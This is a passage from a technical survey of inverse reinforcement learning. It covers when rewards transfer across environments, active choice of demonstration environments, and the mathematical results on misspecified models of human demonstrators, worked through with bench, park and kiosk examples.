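Some rewards can't be determined no matter how many environments the observer sees. Rolland and colleagues proved this for any task with a variable that changes independently of the agent's actions, such as the weather or the stock market. If the walker enjoys rain equally on both benches, her behavior won't reveal it. This ambiguity is harmless as long as she can't affect the weather in the new environment either, so Rolland and colleagues treat transfer to a particular new environment as a separate goal that is easier than full identification.

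### How different the environments must be

With a finite number of recordings, passing the rank test may mean very little. In environment 2, the walker would try for the sun 71.1% of the time under the logarithmic reward and 69.4% under the true reward. An observer would need about 2,900 recorded choices for this gap to be twice the standard error.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) constructs a worse case, with a good state worth 1 and a bad state worth 0. In the first environment the agent moves to the bad state 75% of the time whatever it does, and in the second 25% of the time, except that one action in one state has a very slightly different effect. This slight difference is enough to pass the rank test. But the agent has almost no control in either environment, so its behaviour is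 almost no evidence of its goals, and even the reversed reward nearly fits both experts. In a third environment, one action keeps the agent in the good state and the other takes it out. With the true reward the agent leaves the good state 34% of the time, and with the reversed reward it leaves 64% of the time.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replaced the yes-or-no test with an angle. The reward changes that go unnoticed in one environment form a flat subspace, like a line or a plane, in the space of all rewards. Two environments have two such subspaces. They always share the direction of the constant, so the smallest angle between them is zero. The next one, the *second principal angle* θ₂, measures how far apart they are otherwise. If each expert is within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the recovered reward, then in *any* new environment the loss from using that reward is at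 most

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

where η and σ are constants that depend on the entropy bonus and the task.

The benches show how much the angle matters. The last column of this table gives the error in the gap between $w_{\text{sun}}$ and $w_{\text{shade}}$ when the observer mismeasures the log-odds of her choices in environment 2 by 0.1. For the decoy, the gap itself is 10.

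| How often switching fails in environment 2 | Second principal angle | 1/sin²(θ₂/2) | Error in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03° | 16 million | 110 |
| 10% | 0.31° | 130,000 | 10 |
| 50% | 2.7° | 1,800 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 42° | 8 | 0.1 |

All four rows pass the rank test, but in the first row, the observer has no realistic chance of ruling out the decoy. The most useful second environment is the one where switching never works. The walker's choice then doesn't affect her future, so it depends only on the immediate rewards.

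The constants in the bound also tend to be large, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say. For the benches, one factor in the multiplier is at least e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. They add that the bound covers the worst case, so real performance may be much better. The bound also gets worse as the expert becomes more consistent, because a walker who picks the sun every time shows that she prefers it but not by how much.

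They also proved that a reward learned from a single expert in one environment transfers to another if the *largest* principal angle between the two environments is small. So demonstrations should come either from environments that differ a lot from each other or from one that closely resembles the environment where the reward will be used.

The experiment used a gridworld with wind. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind, and the recovered reward was tested under a south wind and with the controls shifted round. Transfer improved as the wind grew stronger and the angle wider. The experts supplied between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations, which a program can generate easily but which would require a very large study to collect from people.

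### Letting the method choose the environments

If demonstrations are hard to collect and environments are easy to alter, it makes sense to let the method select the environment for the expert's next demonstration. A robotics laboratory, for example, can change an object's weight or friction in moments, but each demonstration needs a skilled operator.

Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked for environments where the current estimate of the reward was likely to perform worst. In their simulations, this gave more robust rewards from fewer demonstrations than picking environments at random, but they did not prove a theorem about how many demonstrations the method needs.

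Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied one. Their method starts with a warm-up, in which the expert demonstrates in each available environment in turn. It then repeats four steps:

1. Fit a reward to all the demonstrations so far.
2. For every available environment, compute the optimal policy under that reward and how sensitive the policy is to each possible change in the reward.
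3. Find the environment that is most sensitive to changes the earlier demonstrations have left uncertain.
4. Request the next demonstrations there.

After $n$ rounds of $m$ demonstrations, the loss in a new environment $P$ is of the order

$$\frac{d_\star\,d_U}{nm}+g_\perp(P)\,B^2$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $d_U$ is the number of independent aspects of the reward that the available environments can reveal, $d_\star$ is a related quantity that allows for noise, and $B$ is a limit on the size of the reward. The first term shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. It doesn't depend on the number of available environments, so adding redundant ones to the list costs nothing after the warm-up.

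No number of demonstrations reduces the second term. The factor $g_\perp(P)$ measures how strongly behaviour in $P$ depends on aspects of the reward that *none* of the available environments reveals. If switching always works in the only available environment, even years of demonstrations from the walker would not rule out the decoy. Choosing well from the list of environments speeds up learning, but removing this error requires a list with environments that reveal the missing aspects of the reward.

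The first experiments used randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Villin and colleagues built sets of 10 training environments and gave each method 100 demonstrations of 100 steps. They then tested the results in 1,000 unseen environments and recorded the worst loss. They aimed for every pair of environments in a "uniformly diverse" set to differ by a similar amount. In "arbitrarily diverse" sets, some environments differ greatly from the rest. The losses below are multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs.

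| Method | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Buening and colleagues | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Adversarial imitation in one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
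| Imitation made robust to varied dynamics | 4.91 | 24.47 |

In the uniformly diverse sets, most of the benefit comes from using several environments. Taking them in turn cuts the loss from 18.18 to 3.15, and choosing them actively only lowers it to 2.86. Active choice matters more in the arbitrarily diverse sets, where it cuts the loss by about a third compared with taking them in turn.

IRL in one environment did worse than behaviour cloning in both columns. The inferred reward transferred slightly worse than the copied policy, even though better transfer is the usual argument for inferring a reward. This fits the theory, since a reward inferred from one environment can contain arbitrary shaping that hurts performance in others.

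The results also suggest that angles between pairs of environments poorly predict how well a whole set transfers. Villin and colleagues report an average second principal angle of only 0.03 radians in the uniformly diverse sets, far below the target of 0.79, and 0.57 in the arbitrarily diverse sets. Based on the pairwise bound, the arbitrarily diverse sets should have transferred better, but their losses were several times larger. Presumably, ten environments together can identify the reward even when no pair of them can.

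In the second set of experiments, the method could choose from 100 mazes, each with 49 cells and three goals of different value. Active choice without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match what taking turns achieved with 100. With the warm-up, it caught up after about 60. The version without a warm-up gave the best results, but the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem requires a warm-up whose length can't be computed exactly in practice, so Villin and colleagues used a third of the demonstrations.

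They also tried choosing the whole sequence of environments in advance, which would make it easier to schedule human participants. This worked nearly as well in the random environments, but in the mazes it was worse than taking turns.

### Transfer from a single environment

Often the demonstrations already exist and all come from one place. Something other than a second environment then has to settle the ambiguity.

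*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) resolves the ambiguity in the reward by assuming that the reward of one action, or the average reward over several, is known in every state. An observer who knew the reward for staying on each bench could rule out the decoy, which gives −1 for staying in the shade instead of 0. Economists have long used such *anchors*. With people, it is difficult to find an action whose reward is really known in every state.

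Given the anchor, Hao and colleagues study how errors in the estimated reward affect planning in the new environment. If the reward is estimated first and then used for planning, any error in it directly affects the plan. They instead solve both problems together and prove that this cancels the leading effect of the reward error, although errors from estimating the dynamics remain.

They tested both procedures in a simulator of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The simulator had 128 patient states and 8 treatment combinations, and the anchor was to give no treatment. With 2,500 simulated patients in the original environment, solving both problems together cut the mean squared error of the estimated state values in the new environment from 83.4 to 6.7, but the loss from the resulting treatment decisions fell only from 0.171 to 0.168.

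The "clinician" in the hospital simulation is a constructed expert, not a real doctor, and the theory assumes that it acts optimally for the maximum-entropy objective. A real doctor may withhold treatment for reasons that the simulator leaves out, such as a patient's wishes. It would also be hard to specify in advance the value of "no treatment" for each of 128 kinds of patient.

Lazzati and Metelli instead accept that many rewards fit the demonstrations. They average a bounded set of these rewards into a "reward centroid", and planning with it gives a compromise between the policies the individual rewards would produce. This is a sensible hedge if nothing more is known, but the average depends on which rewards the set includes and may not be close to the expert's own reward.

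A different problem arises when the expert and the learner face different dynamics during learning itself. Viano and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, studied standard maximum-entropy IRL in this situation. Suppose the walker demonstrates in environment 1, where she spends 71% of her time in the sun, and a robot in environment 2 tries to match that figure. With her true reward the robot would reach only 69%, so it infers a reward of 1.1 for sun instead of 1. Viano and colleagues proved a tight upper bound on the performance lost to such a mismatch. Their remedy is to train the learner to handle disturbances to its dynamics. This requires an estimate of the size of the mismatch, and overestimating it has different effects from underestimating it.

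### An expert who is never confused

Most of these results assume that the expert has the same reward in every environment, knows the dynamics of each, and chooses actions with a known amount of randomness. A computed expert satisfies all three assumptions by construction.

The inferred reward is sensitive to the assumption that the walker is equally random in both environments. Suppose she finds environment 2 slightly confusing and tries for the sun 60% of the time instead of 69%. An observer who assumes that her randomness hasn't changed will infer a reward about halfway to the decoy, with 5.5 for leaving the sun and −5 for leaving the shade. This reward fits both environments perfectly, so the observer can't tell from the data that it is wrong, and more recordings would only add support for it. The second environment removes the ambiguity because the observer treats a small change in behaviour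 as evidence about the reward, but with a person, some of that change may come from confusion.

The mazes raise a similar problem. About a third of them had no route to any goal, and the active method often selected these. Villin and colleagues explain that the simulated expert, with no reachable goal, chooses uniformly among its actions, which shows that all the cells it can reach are equally good. This corresponds to the last row of the bench table, where switching never works and choices depend only on immediate rewards. Selecting these mazes is a good choice if the expert really behaves this way.

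A person in a sealed maze may search every corner, recheck a wall, or give up and stand still. If the walker learns that the other bench is always taken, she may well sit in the sun 95% of the time. The method would infer that she dislikes *trying* to leave, by 2.9 units per attempt, although she has only stopped expecting her attempts to work. If she also stays put 95% of the time when she is in the shade, no single reward fits both this environment and environment 1, which would at least show that something is wrong with the model.

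Villin and colleagues extend their theorem to imperfect experts, but this adds a further error that more demonstrations don't remove. The extension covers an expert who follows the same slightly different reward in every environment, such as a person who is a little mistaken about the goal. It doesn't cover someone who explores in one maze and gives up in the next. The simulated expert also acts optimally from its first step in a maze it has never seen, whereas a person would need time to learn the layout, and the method would treat their wrong turns as preferences.

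## Mathematical results on wrong models of the demonstrator

People don't follow any of the standard behavioural models exactly, so a reward inferred from their behaviour will be wrong to some degree. If small errors in the model always led to small errors in the reward, good results with simulated experts would be encouraging for any demonstrator who roughly fits the model. Researchers have proved that small model errors lead to small reward errors in some settings but can lead to large ones in others. These results are consistent because they make different assumptions about which rewards the demonstrator could have.

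### Goals and mistakes can explain the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that an observer who distrusts the standard behavioural models cannot learn both the behavioural model and the reward from demonstrations without further assumptions. They call the behavioural model a *planner*, a function $p$ that turns a reward into a policy and contains all of a person's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner $p$ and a reward $R$ together explain a policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$.

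Suppose the walker in the park always goes by the fork. Each row of this table explains her behaviour perfectly:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses the best route | Likes the kiosk, dislikes the puddle |
| Follows the same habit whatever the reward | Zero for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action she in fact takes, 0 for the rest |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action she in fact takes, 0 for the rest |
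| Chooses the worst route | Dislikes the kiosk, likes the puddle |

For every policy and every reward, there is a planner that turns that reward into that policy, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward. A second environment ruled out the decoy reward for the benches only because the observer knew how the walker planned. Without that knowledge, a second environment doesn't help, since a demonstrator who acts from habit can have a different habit in each environment. Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever policy a machine adopts, some reward that fits the behaviour makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

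When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation contains enough information to compute the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The three middle rows consist of that description and a few short instructions, which makes them about as simple as an explanation can be. The last row is the first row with two minus signs added, so a preference for simplicity can't separate a person's goals from their exact opposite.

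Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the three middle ones. They argue that a full account of human error needs a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. The argument about minus signs doesn't depend on this conjecture. It holds for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, though not for every possible language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

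People nevertheless infer each other's goals all the time, and they often agree on what those goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about goals and rationality that they did not learn from observation. An IRL method also needs such assumptions, and its behavioural model contains them.

### Measuring how wrong a reward is

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put this in mathematical form. Let $f$ be the behavioural model that the method assumes and $g$ the one that the demonstrator really follows. With unlimited data, the method settles on some reward $R_h$ that satisfies

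$$f(R_h)=g(R^*)$$

where $R^*$ is the demonstrator's true reward. The model $f$ is *robust* to $g$ if every such $R_h$ is close enough to $R^*$. The definition also requires that $f$ work when it is correct and that $g$ never produce a policy that $f$ treats as impossible.

In this first paper, "close enough" meant that the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate proved that this happens exactly when the rewards differ by scaling, potential shaping, or *redistribution*, which changes the rewards for landing in different next states while keeping the average for each action the same. The test is pass-or-fail, so a reward that swaps two nearly equal policies fails, as does one that completely reverses the order.

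*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaced the test with a distance between rewards. Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, would be misleading here because it counts harmless rescaling as a difference. It can also place two rewards close together when they rank policies in opposite orders, as happens when the same reward is multiplied by 0.001 and by −0.001.

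They used a distance from Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, whose title is short for standardised reward comparison. It first looks for the smallest reward, $c(R)$, that shaping and redistribution can produce from $R$. It then rescales this to length 1 and takes half the Euclidean distance:

$$d(R_1,R_2)=\frac12\left\lVert\frac{c(R_1)}{\lVert c(R_1)\rVert_2}-\frac{c(R_2)}{\lVert c(R_2)\rVert_2}\right\rVert_2$$

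The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A reward that ranks all policies equally is 0.5 away from any reward that doesn't. Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly unrelated rewards, but by this formula unrelated rewards are 0.71 apart. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, which is still a large error.

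STARC's main advantage over EPIC is that it bounds the damage from both above and below. If the distance is small, optimising the wrong reward can lose only a small share of the gap in return between the best and worst policies. A large distance means that there are two policies for which choosing by the wrong reward loses a lot of return. Skalse and colleagues also compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with lost return was 0.86 for a STARC distance and 0.78 for EPIC. STARC was less precise for a simulated robot arm with continuous movements, where they had to estimate the distance from samples. The estimates were 0.90 for two equivalent rewards and 1.71 for opposite rewards.

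A STARC distance also applies only to one environment and one discount factor. In environment 1, where switching benches always works, the distance between the decoy reward and the walker's true reward is 0. In environment 2, where switching fails half the time, the decoy makes her indifferent between all policies, so the distance is 0.5.

### Small errors that can ruin the reward

Skalse and Abate found an exact condition for when a person's departures from the Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy models are harmless. As long as she sometimes tries every action, her policy is the one that an ideal Boltzmann agent would follow for *some* reward, whatever mistakes she makes. Her mistakes are harmless if that reward is always close to her own. For example, a walker who thinks every puddle is slightly deeper than it is meets the condition, because she acts like an ideal walker who dislikes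 puddles slightly more. The condition concerns the behavioural model, so it applies to every algorithm built on that model.

Inverse reinforcement learning is robust to few natural errors in the model of the demonstrator. Even a small disturbance to the policy can make the inferred reward badly wrong. A Boltzmann walker who cares only about the puddle goes by the fork 50.25% of the time if the puddle carries a penalty of 0.01, and 49.75% of the time if it carries a reward of 0.01. These opposite rewards produce policies that differ by only half a percentage point. Skalse and Abate proved that every continuous behavioural model has this problem. For any tolerance, there are two rewards almost as far apart as possible whose policies differ by less than the tolerance.

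They accept that this example isn't very worrying, since few people are so close to indifferent about everything. Requiring rewards to have some minimum size doesn't solve the problem, because a reward can consist of a large amount of shaping and a tiny preference. The theorem doesn't apply to the optimal model, which isn't continuous. But many rewards share a best policy and rank the other policies differently, so the optimal model can't guarantee a small STARC distance even for a demonstrator who is truly optimal.

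The result for the discount factor is more surprising. Suppose the walker's discount factor is 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.91. Take the park's reward, subtract 270 for stepping onto the bridge, and add 300 for stepping from the bridge to the kiosk. At a discount factor of 0.9, the later 300 is worth exactly 270 now, so the changes cancel:

| | Original reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gate to bridge | −3 | −273 |
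| Bridge to kiosk | 9 | 309 |
| Value of the bridge route at γ = 0.9 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Value of the fork route at γ = 0.9 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Value of the bridge route at γ = 0.91 | 5.19 | 8.19 |
| Value of the fork route at γ = 0.91 | 7.19 | 7.19 |

Under the Boltzmann model, walkers with either reward behave the same way, going by the fork 88% of the time, so the observer has to give the same answer for both. But at the discount factor the observer assumes, the fork is better under the original reward and the bridge is better under the altered one, so the answer will be wrong for at least one walker.

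More generally, potential shaping at the true discount factor γ can add $\gamma x$ to the first step and subtract $x$ from the second. At an assumed discount factor γ′, this changes the value of the route by

$$(\gamma-\gamma')\,x$$

and $x$ can be any number. With a huge positive $x$ and a huge negative one, the two altered rewards become almost exact opposites at γ′, and no single answer is much closer than 0.5 to both. Skalse and Abate proved that this happens in every environment where actions have any effect, for any difference between the two discount factors. Measuring the distance at the true discount factor doesn't help. The method then treats many rewards as equivalent because they agree at 0.91, and some of these are far from the truth at 0.9.

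No real person would assign a reward of −273 to stepping onto a bridge. If the assumed discount factor were 0.901 instead of 0.91, the altered rewards would have to be about ten times more extreme to have the same effect. But a learned reward can also cause the problem, since a neural network can represent large values that cancel at the wrong discount factor, and the demonstrations would not reveal this.

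Researchers are also far from knowing people's discount factors to two decimal places, and people may not discount by a constant factor at all. An essay by Steinhardt and Evans on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, describes Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and writes it on the last day. They fitted a model of a noisy but otherwise optimal agent, who would do the work at once or never. After six days of delay, this model assigned a very high probability to Alice not caring about the paper. When she finished it, the model treated all her behavior as noise, and the probability returned roughly to its starting value. A model that allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the pull of immediate rewards is especially strong, never assigned a high probability to her not caring. Skalse and Abate leave open whether a version of their theorem holds for hyperbolic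 discounting.

Errors about the dynamics cause the same kind of failure. Suppose a walker on ice tries to step right and lands directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for any of these moves, and another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one. Both reverse the signs for moves to the left. On ice, both rewards average 1 for trying to go right, so walkers with either reward behave identically. On dry ground, where every step goes straight, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left. An observer who mistakes the ice for dry ground sees the same behaviour from both walkers, so can't infer both rewards correctly. The example is adapted from Skalse and Abate, who proved that *any* error in the transition probabilities can have this effect.

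Forbidding rewards that depend on where the walker lands is not enough, as the bench example shows. A more extreme decoy gives 19 for leaving the sun, 1 for staying there, −2 for staying in the shade and −20 for leaving it. In environment 1 it still produces the same behaviour as the true reward, but in environment 2 it is the exact opposite of the true reward, at distance 1. If the observer wrongly believes that switching fails 1% of the time rather than 50%, a complete reversal is still possible, but it requires a decoy that gives 1,783 for leaving the sun.

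Skalse and Abate found that one common error, assuming the wrong β in the Boltzmann model or the wrong α in the maximum-entropy model, does no harm. The inferred reward is the true one multiplied by a positive number, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. For example, an observer who assumes β = 2 when the true value is 1 halves every reward. The result requires β to be the same throughout, so it doesn't cover a walker who is more confused in one environment than another. It also requires a method that is free to rescale every reward. If the method holds the kiosk's reward at 10 and infers only the puddle's penalty, it gets 1 instead of 2, and the two are no longer in the right proportion.

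### Conditions that keep the error small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They describe the reward by parameters θ, such as the puddle's penalty, and choose the values that make the recorded actions most probable under the assumed model. They measure the model's error by the *KL divergence*, the average logarithm of how many times more probable the demonstrator's actions are under the true policy than under the assumed one. It is zero when the two policies agree.

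They also begin with a negative result. In any task with continuous actions, for any assumed model and any set of recordings, they can construct a demonstrator whose policy is arbitrarily close to the model in every state, but whose reward the method gets badly wrong. The squared error exceeds half the largest value that the range of parameters allows, so it is unbounded only if the range is unbounded.

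In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. A parameter near 0 means she prefers low numbers, and one near 1 means she prefers high ones. Her parameter is near 0, but in a tiny interval around one high number, her probability density is a billion times what the model predicts. If the interval is narrow enough, she still almost never picks from it, so her policy hardly differs from the model's. But if the only recorded choice falls there, the method infers a parameter near 1.

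Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because someone has to design the quirk around the recordings, and the recordings don't represent what the person usually does. Their main theorem excludes such cases by assuming *strong log-concavity*. Imagine plotting the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameter. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least $c$. Under this assumption,

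$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert_2^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\big\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big]$$

where $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred parameter, $\theta^*$ the true one, $\tilde\pi$ the assumed model and $\pi^*$ the demonstrator's policy. The average on the right runs over the states that the demonstrator visits. The bound is linear in the divergence, but it limits the *squared* error, so halving the error takes a quarter of the divergence.

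With unlimited data, the inferred parameter gives the recordings the highest average log-probability that the assumed model can achieve. Because of the curvature, the true parameter scores lower by at least $c/2$ times the squared error. The true parameter's score falls short of a perfect description of the behaviour by at most the divergence, and no parameter can score above a perfect description, so $c/2$ times the squared error is at most the divergence. This argument needs the curvature only in the assumed model, where the observer can check it, and only on average over the visited states. Hong and colleagues require it of both policies and in every state. Taken literally, their condition rules out even the park example, because the walker has only one path onward from the bridge and the puddle's penalty can't affect her choice there.

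Log-concavity means roughly that once raising a parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, a higher reward for chocolate won't make them switch back to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple exception in a grid of nine squares, where going up is the best move when the parameter is below 4 or above 6 but not in between. They report that the condition held for many of the natural biases in their gridworld and lunar-landing experiments, including a policy learned from human players.

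They also bounded the divergence that particular errors can cause. For a wrong discount factor, the bound is

$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\;|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. A similar formula covers wrong dynamics. Both shrink to zero with the error, which is the opposite of Skalse and Abate's result.

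### Why the two results differ

| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Possible rewards | A family in which exactly one reward fits the data | All rewards, unless the observer has grounds to exclude some |
| Distance between rewards | Squared difference in parameters | STARC |
| Kind of guarantee | Average over sets of recordings | Worst case over rewards |
| Effect of a slightly wrong discount factor | Error shrinks with the mistake | Error can be large for any mistake |

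The first row matters most. In the earlier example, the maximum-entropy walker has a discount factor of 0.9. If the observer assumes 0.91 and the only unknown is the puddle's penalty, the observer infers a penalty of 1.993 instead of 2. If the penalty could be anything from 0 to 5, the main theorem of Hong and colleagues limits the error to about 0.03, which is a useful guarantee. Their formula for the discount factor gives a much looser bound of 40 on the divergence, which is actually about 0.0000015.

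If the observer allows every possible reward, including the one with −273 and 309, the guarantee no longer holds. Moving from the original reward towards the altered one doesn't change the walker's behaviour, so the likelihood is flat in that direction, $c$ is zero and $2/c$ is infinite. The uniqueness and curvature assumptions exclude exactly the rewards that Skalse and Abate use in their proofs.

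Skalse and Abate criticise the earlier paper by Hong and colleagues, pointing out that more than one reward fits the data in most real problems, that squared distance can hide a reversed ranking, and that log-concavity is an opaque condition that the paper leaves mostly unexamined. Hong and colleagues partly anticipate these criticisms. They call the assumption of a unique reward "rather strong" and explain that they wanted to study wrong models separately from ambiguity. They also suggest better distances as future work, and warn that relying on the bound when log-concavity fails could lead to catastrophic errors that nobody notices.

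Hong and colleagues' objection to their own adversarial construction also applies to much of Skalse and Abate's work. A single strange reward is enough to make a model count as fragile, even if the model works for almost every reward a person might have. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest limiting the analysis to likely rewards, such as simple ones. This could restore a guarantee, but only if the remaining rewards include the true one.

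Neither squared error nor STARC distance is right for every purpose. If the walker's true reward is −0.01 and the learner infers 0.01, the squared error is negligible but the STARC distance is the largest possible. She would barely notice the mistake if her other rewards are on the scale of the kiosk's 10. But a small squared error in a large network's parameters may be very weak evidence of what the reward will make a machine do.

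Wrong models can also lead to wrong conclusions when the rewards are ordinary. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal can do better, but a minor error in how it connects the task to the goal could bring its accuracy below 99%. The method would then select the wrong explanation. The decisions that distinguish the two explanations are so rare that the likelihood is almost flat between them. In terms of the bound, $c$ is tiny, so even a small divergence allows a large error.

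The bound is also limited in practice because it depends on how well the assumed model would predict the person given her *true* reward, which nobody knows. Observers can only measure how well the model fits with the reward they inferred, and a good fit doesn't imply a small divergence under the true reward. For example, the Boltzmann model perfectly fitted the demonstrator who paused to think for 60% of the recorded steps, but the inferred reward favored doing nothing.

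The case for applying IRL to people therefore depends largely on what the observer already knows about the reward. If a few well-chosen parameters describe the reward, modest errors in the model of the demonstrator can be tolerable, although the reward may also depend on things those parameters leave out. If the reward is flexible and the observer has no such knowledge, there is no theoretical guarantee that even modest errors are tolerable. Skalse and Abate don't expect researchers to eliminate either ambiguity or misspecification, except possibly in very narrow domains.

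### Demonstrators who are still learning

These results all treat the demonstrator's policy as fixed, but people often improve while an observer is recording them. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked what an observer can infer from someone who is learning from scratch. The learner acts, sees the reward and adjusts, while the observer sees only the actions.

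Suppose the kiosk sells tea, coffee and juice, and the walker is finding out which she likes. One weak assumption is that she is a *no-regret* learner, meaning that her average loss from not always ordering the best drink shrinks towards zero. The observer can then learn only her favourite. If she always orders tea, she may value all three drinks equally, or she may value only tea, and she has no regret either way. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this example to prove that no method is guaranteed to recover the rest of her preferences. The observer can keep track of her favourite simply by guessing that it's whatever she ordered last. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the total loss from acting on these guesses is at most 1 more than her own.

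That would be enough for a machine that fetches her usual drink, but not if the kiosk ran out of tea.

The observer can learn more if the walker chooses by the Boltzmann rule and her estimates of each drink's value approach the true values. She then still orders the lesser drinks sometimes, and how often she orders them shows how much she likes them. The method counts all her orders so far, takes logarithms and divides by β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that its average error falls to zero over time, at a rate that depends on how fast she learns.

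Early mistakes can bias the estimates for a long time. Suppose tea is worth 2, coffee 1 and juice 0, with β = 1, and for her first 100 orders she has the values of tea and juice swapped. The method would typically estimate the gap between tea and juice as 1.42 after 1,000 orders and 1.93 after 10,000, when the true gap is 2. Discarding the early orders would help, but the observer would have to know when she had stopped learning.

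The guarantee also requires the observer to know β, and it weakens if she rarely orders one of the drinks. In tasks with more than one state, the method recovers long-run values rather than immediate rewards, and it assumes that the observer knows the sum of the values in each state. Demonstrations from a single environment don't provide this sum.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the Boltzmann rule is not a theory of learning and doesn't capture people's limited ability to work out what things are worth. A real customer who happened to get one bad cup of coffee might never order it again. Her estimate of coffee's value would then never approach the truth, and the observer would wrongly conclude that she dislikes coffee.

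### A benchmark with no misspecification

In the ideal benchmark, the simulated expert follows the assumed model exactly, so $f=g$. Hong and colleagues' divergence and error bound are then both zero. For Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy experts, Skalse and Abate's results imply that with unlimited data the inferred reward ranks all policies correctly in the demonstration environment. Both theories predict success, so a good score can't show which better describes the effect of a slightly wrong model. The error might grow gradually from zero, or jump as soon as the assumed discount factor is off by 0.001.

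Making the expert noisier doesn't settle this. If the noise follows the Boltzmann rule with a constant β, and the method can rescale the whole reward, extra noise is the only common error that the theorems show to be harmless to the ranking. A method that works for experts at five levels of randomness may still fail for a person who is slightly more impatient than it assumes. A more informative test would give the expert a different discount factor from the one the method assumes, or false beliefs about the dynamics, and increase the difference step by step while keeping the true reward fixed. The growth of the error would then show whether the worst cases arise for rewards that people might plausibly have.

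## Experiments with simulated human errors

Hong and colleagues ran a small version of such a test in three gridworlds of 8 by 4 squares. An agent can reach a distant goal worth 3, stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, or fall into lava and get nothing. Each move has a 30% chance of slipping in a direction the agent didn't choose. The observer is given everything except the goal's value and assumes that the demonstrator is noisily optimal. In each set of runs, the simulated demonstrator had one flaw, which the experimenters made gradually worse. In one set, its model put the chance of a slip below 30%, and in another, its discount factor was below the correct 0.98.

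A demonstrator that underestimated the risk of slipping headed for the dangerous goal, and a short-sighted one settled for the waypoint. The error in the inferred value grew gradually as the demonstrator's policy moved away from the assumed one. The same happened in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, when the demonstrator misjudged the engines' power or had stopped training early. But the reward always had only one unknown number, such as the pad's position. This ruled out the flexible rewards behind Skalse and Abate's worst cases, so the experiments support the optimistic theory only in the kind of setting it assumes.

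### How researchers build the errors

A rational agent can plan by repeating one calculation, the *Bellman update*, until the values stop changing:

$$V(s)\leftarrow\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulates each error by changing one part of this formula. Other researchers have changed what the agent believes, notices or has had time to learn.

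| Error | How to build it |
|---|---|
| Random noise | Replace the maximum with the Boltzmann rule |
| Short-sightedness | Lower γ, or plan only a few steps ahead |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Multiply a reward $d$ steps away by $1/(1+kd)$ |
| Overconfidence about control | Raise each transition probability to a power $n$ above 1, then rescale |
| Optimism | Inflate the probabilities of good outcomes |
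| False beliefs | Plan with the wrong dynamics, or as if a closed shop were open |
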